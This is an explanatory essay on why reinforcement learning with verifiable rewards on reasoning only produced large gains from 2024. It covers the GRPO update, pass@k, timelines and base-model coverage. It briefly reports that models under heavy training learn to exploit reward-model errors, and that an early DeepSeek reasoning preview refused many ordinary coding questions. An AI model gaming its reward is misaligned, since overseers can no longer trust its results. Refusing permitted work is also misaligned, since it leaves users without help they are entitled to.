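# Why reinforcement learning on reasoning succeeded only from 2024

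## How reinforcement learning on reasoning works, and what happened in 2024

In reinforcement learning on reasoning, a language model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers tried versions of the idea from 2022 onwards and got modest gains. Between September 2024 and January 2025, OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China presented models that solved about three quarters of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, where OpenAI's previous model had solved about one in ten. The reason these larger gains did not come earlier is still disputed. Possible explanations include better starting models, longer answers, simpler algorithms and more computing power. It is also possible that nobody had seriously tried before.

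Nathan Lambert calls reinforcement learning "a load-bearing component of frontier model training" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page ranks OpenAI's first reasoning model joint 151st of 247, with 31% on a mock version of the same competition, where the best model now scores 100%.

### Base models, chains of thought and post-training

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pre-training runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters slightly with each passage to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as in an exam paper.

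Post-training is everything a developer does to the model after this stage. The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Most developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly.

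A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. A network does a fixed amount of calculation per token, so a model that must answer at once can do little calculation first, while one that writes out steps can do more and build on its intermediate results. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. Google's PaLM 2-M model got 19.4% right when tuned to state answers directly, and 58.6% when tuned on worked solutions. Worked solutions are expensive to write, but reinforcement learning on reasoning needs only questions and their final answers, which are easy to find.

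### The training loop

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The developer starts with questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each question, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it estimates, so that the attempts differ. One complete attempt, including its chain of thought, is called a rollout.

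A program then scores every rollout. In mathematics, the model usually puts its final answer in a box, and the program compares it with the known solution. In Lambert's example, the task is to find the sum of all primes below 20, and a rollout earns a reward of 1 if the box contains 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's solution against unit tests, which are pairs of inputs and expected outputs. A training step then changes the parameters slightly to make the rewarded rollouts more probable and the others less probable. The updated model attempts the next batch of questions, and the cycle repeats, often returning to the same questions many times.

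The checker tests only the final answer, so a chain of thought that reaches the correct answer through two mistakes that cancel out earns the full reward. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that when they sampled at a higher temperature, more of the correct answers came with bad reasoning, and training on those made the model worse. Phan and colleagues also saw correct answers reached through bad reasoning, but their model still improved on most tasks. They thought this might be because they had started from a stronger model.

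*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a short recipe for training DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek used a fixed prompt to instruct the model to reason first and then answer, with a pair of tags around each part. It gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for following the format. It did not use reward models for reasoning tasks, because a model under heavy training learns to exploit their errors. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps.

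### One update, worked through

The mathematics behind the training step is short. Write π(o|q) for the probability that the model produces rollout o on question q, and r(o) for the reward. The aim is to raise the expected reward:

J = Σ π(o|q) r(o), summed over every possible rollout.

Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible texts is astronomical. Its gradient, the direction in parameter space along which J rises fastest, has a more convenient form:

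∇J = E[ r(o) ∇log π(o|q) ]

E is an average over rollouts that the model samples, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. For each rollout, the training software computes the parameter change that would make it more probable, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages the results. With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong rollouts contribute nothing, and the procedure is close to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. Zelikman and colleagues made this point about their method in 2022.

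Later algorithms also push away from wrong rollouts. They subtract a baseline from every reward, so that a wrong answer scores below zero. Subtracting a constant leaves the average direction unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own samples, and a good choice of constant makes the estimate much less noisy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used, takes its baseline from the other rollouts on the same question, which saves training the second network that the older PPO algorithm needs for the purpose. Each rollout gets an "advantage":

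A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model produces 16 rollouts on a question and 4 are right. If all 16 follow the required format, the format reward can be ignored, because subtracting the mean removes any constant added to every reward. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.43. Each right rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the 4 right rollouts and lowers that of the 12 wrong ones. It applies the same advantage to every part of a rollout, including any wrong steps.

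A rollout with a rare outcome gets more weight. If only one rollout in 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. If 15 are right, each of them gets +0.26 and the single wrong one gets −3.87.

GRPO limits how far any one batch can move the model. It divides a rollout's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that generated it, and ignores gains beyond a set ratio. With the limit at 20%, the value Lambert and colleagues used in their PPO runs, a right rollout that has become 1.2 times as probable contributes 1.2 × 1.73, or about 2.08, to the objective, and making it 1.3 times as probable adds nothing more. Lowering a wrong rollout's probability below 0.8 times its original value also adds nothing. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

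If all 16 rollouts are right, the mean reward is 1, so every reward minus the mean is 0, and so is every advantage. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The advantages are also 0 if all 16 rollouts are wrong. In both cases the model learns nothing from the question, and the computing time used for the rollouts is wasted. Zelikman and colleagues had the same problem with questions their model always failed. Their training loop stopped making progress on those questions because it had no right answers to learn from. They therefore showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed.

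### pass@1 and pass@k

Two measures of success recur throughout the literature. The chance that a single sampled answer is right is pass@1. The chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right is pass@k. If a model solves a given question with probability p on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the question above, with p = 0.25, pass@1 is 25%, pass@4 is 68% and pass@16 is 99%. The formula also gives the probability that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one right answer to learn from. When p is 0.001, pass@16 is only 1.6%, so about 98% of groups contain no right answer.

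Two models with the same average score on a test can gain different amounts from extra tries, because their successes can be spread differently across questions. One model might solve every question a quarter of the time, while another solves half the questions half the time and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 25%, but with 16 tries per question, the first reaches 99% and the second stays at 50%.

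Consensus, or majority voting, differs from both measures. The model answers many times, and the most common answer counts as its final one. This requires no knowledge of the right answer, whereas a pass@k score requires someone to recognise a correct answer among the k attempts.

### From the first attempts to January 2025

Researchers rewarded models for correct answers before 2024. In March 2022 Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, write out reasoning for thousands of questions. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that led to right answers, then repeated the process. Accuracy reached 10.7% on GSM8K, against 5.8% for the same model fine-tuned to answer directly, and 72.5% against 60.0% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In December 2023 Phan and colleagues introduced TRICE, which uses wrong reasoning as well as right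 in training. It took PaLM 2-M to 77.7% on GSM8K, against 58.6% when the model was tuned on worked solutions. They tuned only a short learned prefix to the prompt, not the model's own parameters. A simpler method that sampled answers and kept the right ones did equally well, at 77.9%. In 2024 VinePPO applied a variant of PPO with right-or-wrong rewards to GSM8K and to MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Some of these gains were large in relative terms, but the best of them came on grade-school problems. Lambert judges that the early methods either failed to scale as the later ones did or improved mathematics or code but weakened general ability.

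In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that no real reinforcement learning on a language model had been "convincingly achieved and demonstrated in an open domain, at scale". He did not count training on human feedback. He called its reward model "just a vibe check", a stand-in for what looks good to raters, and said the language model soon learns to exploit it. He thought the obstacle was the lack of an objective reward for tasks such as summarising an article or telling a joke. The successes that followed came first in mathematics and code, where such a reward exists, so they do not strictly contradict him.

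OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for the strongest US high-school students. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. With one attempt per problem (pass@1), OpenAI's existing model, GPT-4o, scored 9.3%, an early version of o1 called o1-preview scored 44.6%, and o1 itself scored 74.4%. A vote among 64 samples raised o1's score to 83.3%. On MATH, GPT-4o scored 60.3% and o1 scored 94.8%. OpenAI credited a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm and published curves showing that accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time spent thinking. It did not publish the algorithm or the training data, and it hid the raw chains of thought from users, so outsiders could not tell exactly what had produced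 the gains.

The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is also a poor measure of what the reinforcement learning contributed, because the models may have differed in other ways.

Several more models appeared that November. Lambert and colleagues released Tülu 3, a set of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and published the full recipe. The last training stage was RLVR on about 30,000 checkable prompts, which improved the two smaller models only slightly. On the model with 8 billion parameters, MATH rose from 42.0% to 43.7% and GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6%. On the 70-billion model, MATH rose from 62.3% to 63.0% and GSM8K stayed at 93.5%. The 405-billion model gained more on MATH, from 59.9% to 67.3%, but part of that gain only recovered a loss from the previous stage. The project that gave RLVR its name was therefore using essentially the loop described above two months after o1, but its gains were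 far smaller than o1's.

On 27 November Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model that generates long reasoning and questions its own steps before answering. Simon Willison (2024) described it that day in *QwQ* as "clearly inspired by OpenAI's work on reasoning in o1". Alibaba Cloud promoted the model's results on AIME and MATH but did not explain how it was trained, so QwQ is better evidence of how fast a rival could respond than of which method worked. The Decoder noted that DeepSeek had just presented its own reasoning model.

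The method became public in January 2025, in two reports that Lambert dates to the 22nd, one from DeepSeek and one from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. DeepSeek's researchers described two models. They trained the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base using only reinforcement learning with the rule-based rewards, without supervised fine-tuning. During training, its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and voting among its answers raised that to 86.7%, well above the average human entrant. Because these scores compare the same model before and after training, they are much cleaner evidence of the training's effect than anything OpenAI had released. However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers began with a few thousand readable examples and alternated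 supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

Moonshot's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports that its model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, level with o1, compared with 50% for QwQ-32B-Preview. Moonshot's team trained it with the same 0-or-1 reward and also used the mean reward as the baseline. They wrote that in reinforcement learning for language models, "prior published work has not produced competitive results".

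DeepSeek released the weights of its models but not the training data, and other groups tried to reconstruct the rest. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys these replications. Many groups took the short cut of fine-tuning smaller models on chains of thought that R1 had generated, while others ran the reinforcement learning themselves. Lambert lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, a fully open replication of reinforcement learning directly on a base model, under 31 March 2025, less than ten weeks after DeepSeek's report.

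## How to test an explanation of the timing, and whether it could have been done earlier

Other groups reproduced DeepSeek's result quickly, which raises the question of why nobody had done it years earlier. The answer depends partly on what counts as success, because reinforcement learning on reasoning had already met the least demanding standard in 2022.

### Four standards of success

The weakest standard for success is any rise in accuracy. Zelikman and colleagues met it in March 2022, so the question of why success came only from 2024 does not arise under that standard.

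Phan and colleagues reported a gain of nearly 20 points in 2023, but on grade-school questions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME, whose problems are much harder.

One can also require that accuracy keep rising as training continues, so that a laboratory can gain more ability by using more computing. OpenAI's curves for o1 showed this pattern, but Tülu 3 did not follow it. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Finbarr Timbers on the "We are So Back" Era of Reinforcement*, recorded in late 2024, Lambert recalled that the small gain came within the first day of reinforcement learning. When his team trained for days longer, the mathematics scores held up but scores on unrelated tests began to fall.

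That decline is a failure by the remaining standard, which is that the model keeps its other abilities. Lambert thinks most of the innovation was in training a general-purpose model this way without damaging it, since updating a model according to whether its answer is correct is "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning". The reasoning models of late 2024 kept their general abilities to different degrees. Lambert found that DeepSeek's first preview refused many of his coding questions and accepted little besides mathematics, while o1-preview would attempt any kind of question.

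The question is why reinforcement learning on reasoning met the three demanding standards only from 2024: large gains on hard problems, gains that continue with training, and gains that leave other abilities intact. An explanation can work for one standard and not for another. For example, longer answers might explain why accuracy kept rising, but not why the model kept other abilities, such as writing a letter.

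### What an explanation has to establish

Each explanation of the timing names an ingredient and needs three premises about it:

1. Without the ingredient, success by the demanding standards was impossible or far too expensive.
2. The people who tried before 2024 did not have it.
3. They obtained it shortly before the gains appeared.

An explanation of the timing has to show that the method needed something and that this was lacking before 2024. Which of these is harder to show depends on the explanation. Few people doubt that the method needs problems with checkable answers, but researchers had such problems by 2021. Computing power grows every year, so it was scarcer before 2024, but people dispute how much of it the method needed.

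The simplest test is to compare the date the ingredient first existed with the date of the first success. The comparison goes wrong if it uses the date of an announcement. OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024, but Noam Brown, who worked on it, says in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025) that the evidence had convinced him by October or November 2023. Anything first invented in 2024 therefore came too late to explain OpenAI's success, unless OpenAI already had a private equivalent.

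Researchers can also train without the ingredient to see whether the method fails. Open-Reasoner-Zero tested GRPO this way. According to Lambert's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, the project used ordinary PPO with simple rule-based rewards and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. It worked, so GRPO was not necessary. But a removal test run in 2025 shows only which ingredients researchers didn't need in 2025, because a crude algorithm that is good enough for a strong base model may be useless for a weak one.

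The opposite test is to add the ingredient to a set-up that does not work and see whether it starts working. This comes closest to repeating what happened historically. A negative result shows only that the ingredient was not enough by itself, as when DeepSeek's early runs on smaller models failed. Tülu 3 combined Llama 3.1, PPO and checkable problems and gained little, so those three together were not enough either, at least in the way Lambert's team used them.

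Applying the full set of modern reinforcement learning methods to an old model would settle most of the argument. Latent Space's hosts suspect that OpenAI could not have gone from GPT-3 to o1 without first building GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but they call this hypothesis "unablated", meaning that nobody has tested it by trying without the intermediate models.

### Why the last ingredient gets the credit

Suppose a method needs three ingredients, A, B and C, and works as soon as all three exist. If they arrive at times t_A, t_B and t_C, the method first works at

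T = max(t_A, t_B, t_C)

Suppose a suitable algorithm arrived in 2017, problem sets in 2021 and a strong enough base model in 2022. The method would then work from 2022, and the base model would look like the cause. Inventing the algorithm five years earlier would not have changed that date, and building the base model in 2019 would have brought success forward only to 2021, when the problem sets appeared. The base model is therefore the binding constraint, meaning the last missing ingredient. All three contributed to the success because the method needed each of them, but only the base model explains the date.

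Real ingredients are harder to classify as present or missing, because more of one can make up for less of another. If a model solves a question 6% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 63% chance of containing a right answer. A weaker model that solves it 0.1% of the time needs about 1,000 rollouts for the same chance. A laboratory with the weaker model could still have trained on that question by sampling about 60 times as many rollouts. Calling an ingredient "missing" therefore often means that doing without it was too expensive.

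### When each ingredient became available

| Ingredient | Available from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2017 | OpenAI published the algorithm |
| MATH problem set | March 2021 | Academic researchers released it |
| GSM8K problem set | October 2021 | OpenAI released it |
| Models of GPT-4's class | August 2022 inside OpenAI, March 2023 for the public | GPT-4 finished training, then went on release |
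| Context windows of 32,000 tokens or more | March 2023 | OpenAI announced a 32,000-token version of GPT-4 |
| Fast open-source sampling software | June 2023 | Researchers at Berkeley released vLLM |
| GRPO | February 2024 | DeepSeek introduced it in a paper on mathematical reasoning |

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the main inventor of PPO, gave the date for GPT-4's training in a May 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. A context window is the amount of text a model can handle at once, including both question and answer, so it limits the length of a chain of thought. Sampling software matters because generating rollouts takes most of the computing. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3, a fully open model from 2025, generating text took 5 to 14 times as much computing as the training updates, and the processors reserved for the updates were idle about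 75% of the time.

PPO and the two problem sets are too old to have been the last requirement to be met. GRPO can't explain what Brown saw in 2023 because it came later. The remaining candidates are strong models, long context windows and fast sampling. They arrived within a year of each other, so dates alone can't show which was the last one needed.

The dates also differ from one laboratory to another. OpenAI had GPT-4 seven months before the public did, and after its release outsiders could use the model but not train it as they liked. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, which had a context window of 128,000 tokens and whose largest version was roughly comparable to GPT-4. DeepSeek finished its base model, DeepSeek-V3, that December and published R1 the following month. For most of the world, then, the ingredients first became available together in the second half of 2024.

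### Was belief the only thing missing?

A rival explanation holds that none of these arrivals mattered much, and that laboratories could have succeeded earlier if they had tried. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. At least one laboratory had every technical ingredient well before the gains appeared.
2. No laboratory made a serious attempt, because researchers thought poorly of reinforcement learning or had other priorities.
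3. A serious attempt would have worked.
4. What changed was that OpenAI decided to invest, and o1 then convinced everyone else.

The table gives the opening premise limited support. OpenAI had GPT-4 about 14 months before Brown's evidence became conclusive, or seven or eight months if one counts from the 32,000-token version. Neglect could therefore explain about a year of delay at OpenAI, but hardly five years.

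Plenty of evidence shows that reinforcement learning had a poor reputation. Brown recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that it was fashionable until about 2019, and that many researchers lost faith in it after GPT-3 succeeded without it. Lambert's timeline of the field for Interconnects lists "doubt of RL" under 2023. Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1, argues in Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* that most of the field's research from 2017 to 2022 came to nothing because researchers fitted their methods to benchmarks and rewarded complicated ideas over simple ones that generalise. Shunyu Yao wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Second Half* that "RL finally works", and that a year earlier most researchers would have laughed at the idea of one recipe for software engineering,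 creative writing and olympiad mathematics.

Priorities also affected the timing. Schulman told Patel that OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort in 2022 went into teaching models to follow instructions, because those models were going into products. As late as May 2024, he described the split of computing between pre-training and post-training as "pretty lopsided" and saw "a lot of low-hanging fruit" in training models on longer tasks. According to Brown, OpenAI was short of computing power in 2023, so scaling up the reasoning work meant taking resources from other projects, and colleagues disagreed about whether it deserved them. One of them left for a competitor before the release of o1 because he or she thought OpenAI was making too much of the discovery. After the release, the competitor reorganised its research around that discovery.

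In Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*, Lambert paraphrases Sholto Douglas of Anthropic and a colleague as saying that people talk about problems for a long time, and that progress begins when somebody persuades a leading laboratory to work on one. This is second-hand and not about reasoning training in particular, but it fits Brown's story.

Some researchers had tried reinforcement learning for reasoning well before 2024. Brown remembers telling Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, over a meal in late 2021 that he thought a general method for reasoning was a long way off. Sutskever replied that maybe it was not that hard. Brown learned only later that Sutskever and others were already using reinforcement learning to work on the problem, and he thinks they had some success. Hunter Lightman, another member of the o1 team, had spent most of his two and a half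 years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics. He and his colleagues built several specialised systems, and the method behind o1 eventually beat them all. Brown says that much of the research leading to o1 "didn't actually pan out", but that OpenAI's leaders kept funding it. People outside OpenAI also had hopes for the approach. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* notes that researchers had long suspected that reinforcement learning on language models would work well, though they did not know whether its successes in games would carry over to tasks such as mathematics.

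Belief therefore fails the test by date at the laboratory that succeeded first, because some of its most senior people already believed in the approach two years before the evidence came in.

They seem not to have known which version would work. Brown says many colleagues saw reinforcement learning as a way to learn more from limited data rather than a way to make use of longer thinking. He and others had long discussions about how to get a model to notice its mistakes and go back. Eventually they tried simply letting it think for longer, as a baseline, and the behaviour appeared. Lightman remembers that Brown kept suggesting this, that it kept working, and that Brown would look at his colleagues as if to ask why they had not already done it. Of all the recollections, this is the best evidence for the belief explanation, because it describes a simple experiment that skilled people had not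 tried. But Brown joined OpenAI after ChatGPT came out, so the story is about the models of 2023 and cannot show that the same experiment would have worked on those of 2021.

As evidence that an earlier attempt would have worked, supporters of the belief explanation can point to how easily others followed. Lambert says that Schulman advised the Tülu team to "just do RL on the outputs", and that they set it up within months and saw the numbers rise. His lecture dates the R1 report to 20 January 2025 and the first release of Open-Reasoner-Zero to 18 February, 29 days later. The replication was therefore faster than the date of its expanded release, 31 March, suggests. Ross Taylor, who worked on reasoning at Meta, holds that neural networks "want to learn" and that almost any method works if people push it hard enough, so the only question is whether it is worth their time.

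Taylor's rule is hard to refute, since one can blame any failure on a lack of effort. His remarks about 2025 count against the strong version of it. By then everyone believed in the method, yet he judges most of the open research on reasoning after R1 to have been unhelpful, because the groups had too little computing power to see what mattered. This is a rough test by addition, in which belief was added without enough resources and the results were poor. The fast replications are weak evidence for a different reason, which is that they used base models from 2024 or later. They show that the recipe was easy to follow once good models existed, which someone who credits the base models would also predict.

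OpenAI itself once backed an idea too soon. In the 2010s, its Universe project collected video games and web tasks on which to train agents, but the project failed. Schulman now calls it "a deeply correct idea, just a decade too early", according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a second-hand summary of an interview.

The remaining premise is that o1 changed everyone's mind. DeepSeek and Alibaba released reasoning models within about eleven weeks of o1, and DeepSeek and Moonshot published their methods on the same day in January 2025. This cluster of successes could have occurred because o1 convinced all the companies at once, or because they were developing strong enough base models at about the same time anyway. DeepSeek's history slightly favours the second explanation, because the company had introduced GRPO for mathematics seven months before o1 and so plainly already thought the approach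 was worth trying. The o1 announcement may still have persuaded DeepSeek to try it on a larger scale.

Brown thinks reasoning models "could have happened earlier", but that the same training would have achieved almost nothing on GPT-2. He also denies that better base models fully explain the timing. He says promising results built up gradually, and credits OpenAI with recognising them and investing heavily. These recollections come from people whose project succeeded, and who have good reason to remember their conviction as decisive, so it is notable that Brown still insists the model needed a minimum level of ability.

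### Handing over the recipe in 2021, 2022 and 2023

One way to test whether an earlier laboratory lacked knowledge or materials is to imagine giving it the complete R1-Zero recipe and assuring it that thousands of training steps will pay off. If it would still fail, the cause must be something other than ignorance or doubt.

In 2021 the best available model would have been GPT-3 or something similar, with a context window of about 2,000 tokens. The recipe would probably fail at the sampling step, because on competition problems nearly every group of 16 rollouts would be entirely wrong, leaving the model nothing to learn from. The laboratory could begin with easier questions and would see some improvement there, as Zelikman and colleagues did with the smaller GPT-J. It might then try to work up to harder questions, but so small a window would leave little room for the long reasoning they require.

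By 2022 sampling would no longer have been the obstacle on problems of moderate difficulty. *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026) reports that Google's Minerva, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 33.6% on MATH with one answer per problem and 50.3% with majority voting. For voting to succeed on about half the problems, the model must have produced right answers to them regularly, so training would have had plenty to reward. The obstacle would have come later, when the model needed to write longer answers. Accuracy and length rose together in R1-Zero's training, and Lambert counts long context windows as a prerequisite for advanced reasoning. GPT-3.5, which finished training at the start of 2022, could handle only about 4,000 tokens. Accuracy would probably have risen for a while and then levelled off, with a respectable gain on MATH and a much smaller one on AIME. Late 2022 is the hardest case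 to judge, because a laboratory that trusted the recipe could have paid to extend the window, and OpenAI, which had GPT-4 from August, would have had the best chance of succeeding.

Whether the recipe would have worked in 2023 depends on who received it. A university group would have had Llama 2, which had a window of 4,096 tokens and was far less able than GPT-4, and would have run into the same problems as in the previous two years. At OpenAI, no step would clearly have failed. It had the model, the long window and the problems to train on, and the training may not have been prohibitively expensive, since R1-Zero's run cost little compared with pre-training its base model. The remaining work was engineering, which Lightman says takes up more of the effort at OpenAI than newcomers from universities expect. OpenAI found a working method on its own that autumn. If it had received the recipe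 in January, it might have had its conclusive evidence by spring, and a model like o1 could have reached the public in early 2024 instead of that September.

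## Base models good enough to find right answers

A laboratory with DeepSeek's recipe in 2021 would probably have failed because its model would hardly ever have solved a competition problem. This suggests a general explanation of the timing:

1. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model already samples.
2. Models before 2024 almost never sampled right answers to hard problems.
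3. The models of 2024 sampled them fairly often.

If all this is true, large gains on hard problems were not possible until base models improved. Experiments support much of the argument. They also show that a model can learn to solve problems it almost never solved before, as long as it can practise on easier ones.

### When a group of rollouts teaches anything

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. If each rollout is right with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts teaches anything is therefore

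1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With 16 rollouts, this comes to 1.6% at p = 0.001, 15% at p = 0.01 and 93% at p = 0.156, R1-Zero's average on AIME 2024 at the start of training. Each of R1-Zero's training steps used 32 questions, of which about 30 would be useful at p = 0.156 and about 5 at p = 0.01. At p = 0.001, only about one question every two steps would be useful.

The figure of 93% is a best case, because it assumes that the model's successes are spread evenly across the questions.

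In *Knapsack RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculated how many rollouts it takes on average to get at least one right and one wrong answer. If each rollout has probability p of being right, the average is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1, which is 3 rollouts at p = 0.5 and 100 at p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, a laboratory needs 229 rollouts for a 90% chance of a useful group, meaning one that contains both right and wrong answers.

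Even so, a run can begin with almost no useful groups and still succeed. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using 8 rollouts per question. Early on, every rollout was wrong in up to about 95% of the groups. The model learned from the few other groups, and this must have helped it with other questions, because after about 70 steps more than 40% of its rollouts contributed to the updates.

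Researchers can also make use of questions that the model never solves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls these questions the "dead zone" and describes a method that gives the model the opening of a known solution, adjusting how much it reveals until some attempts succeed. Zelikman and colleagues used hints for a similar purpose in 2022. Researchers with worked solutions therefore had a known way to get around a low p.

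Entirely wrong groups are useless to GRPO only because it compares each rollout with the group's average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) analyses a variant that gives every right rollout +1 and every wrong one −1. An entirely wrong group then pushes the model away from all its answers, and on average this slightly raises the chance of a right one. The size of the push depends on the gradient of p, which one can write as

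∇p = p × (average of ∇log π over the right answers)

When p is tiny, the push is usually tiny too, so a weak model still has to find right answers under this variant.

The p in these formulas counts only answers that the checker accepts, and a base model may solve a problem without giving the answer in the required format. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) penalised Llama-3.1-8B for answers outside the required box, and its training collapsed. They got better results by rewarding any correct answer, whatever its format. Some models may therefore have looked weaker at mathematics than they were.

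### Coverage

Theorists use the word coverage for the extent to which a base model already gives good answers a reasonable probability. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define it by comparing the base model with the best model that training could reach, written π*:

C = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x), over all questions x and answers y

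C is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model to get a good one, so a low C means good coverage. If the ideal model gives a certain solution with probability 0.5 and the base model gives it with probability 0.0005, C is at least 1,000.

Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model needs at least about C samples, up to a ceiling set by the penalty for drifting from the base model. An algorithm that deliberately seeks out unusual answers can keep the number of answers to be checked small, whatever the coverage. But in mathematics, checking an answer takes much less compute than sampling one, so the limit on sampling is what matters.

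The theorem covers a simplified kind of model, roughly one in which training changes only the last layer. For the question of timing, it implies that poor coverage slows learning in proportion to C but does not make it impossible. The slowdown can be enormous for long solutions. If the base model is half as likely as the ideal one to take the right step at each of 20 points, C is 2^20, or about a million. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores a solution piece by piece can avoid multiplying the slowdown at every step.

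*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies why pre-training produces coverage. It proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for a simpler method, sampling N answers and keeping the best. For GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, it states only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary", so the strict version of the argument's opening premise is still unproved for that algorithm.

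They also show that learning to predict the next token tends to improve coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the usual measure of prediction error. In one experiment, on a task about paths through graphs, coverage got worse late in training while prediction kept improving. They assume that good answers appear reasonably often in the pre-training text. On this account, making a model bigger does little for problems whose solutions are missing from its data.

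### DeepSeek's runs on different base models

DeepSeek first tried this kind of training on two fairly small models: a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers became longer and repetitive, and the extra length did not improve accuracy. DeepSeek then moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and all three gained substantially. The 32-billion model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 training steps. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model and recommends that other researchers use large ones.

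The same report contains evidence that capacity was not the whole problem. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on answers generated with R1. A model of that size can therefore learn long reasoning from examples. The 7-billion-parameter model that failed apparently could not discover such reasoning on its own, as one would expect if the problem was coverage.

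DeepSeek also succeeded with a small model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out before o1 and so could not have learned from the output of reasoning models. It also came out before the 2025 problems, so it could not have memorised them.

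DeepSeek does not give the base model's score before training, so the exact gain is unknown. The failed runs also came early in the project, when DeepSeek's methods may have been worse. Still, 7 billion parameters were enough for a respectable result. One obvious difference between the two models is that Alibaba had specialised the successful one in mathematics.

### Size or mathematical data

Zeng and colleagues offer a fairer comparison because they trained ten base models with the same method and settings. They used GRPO with 8 rollouts per question and about 8,000 training problems from GSM8K and MATH. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, with AIME figures averaged over 32 answers to each problem.

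| Base model | MATH, before | GSM8K, before and after | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 4.2 | 21.2 → 75.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6 | 39.7 → 79.2 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.8 | 36.7 → 49.5 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 19.4 | 28.4 → 78.5 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.6 | 55.7 → 74.4 | 0.1 → 4.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 43.6 | 78.6 → 92.0 | 0.5 → 13.1 |
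| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.6 | 65.5 → 90.2 | 8.6 → 24.0 |
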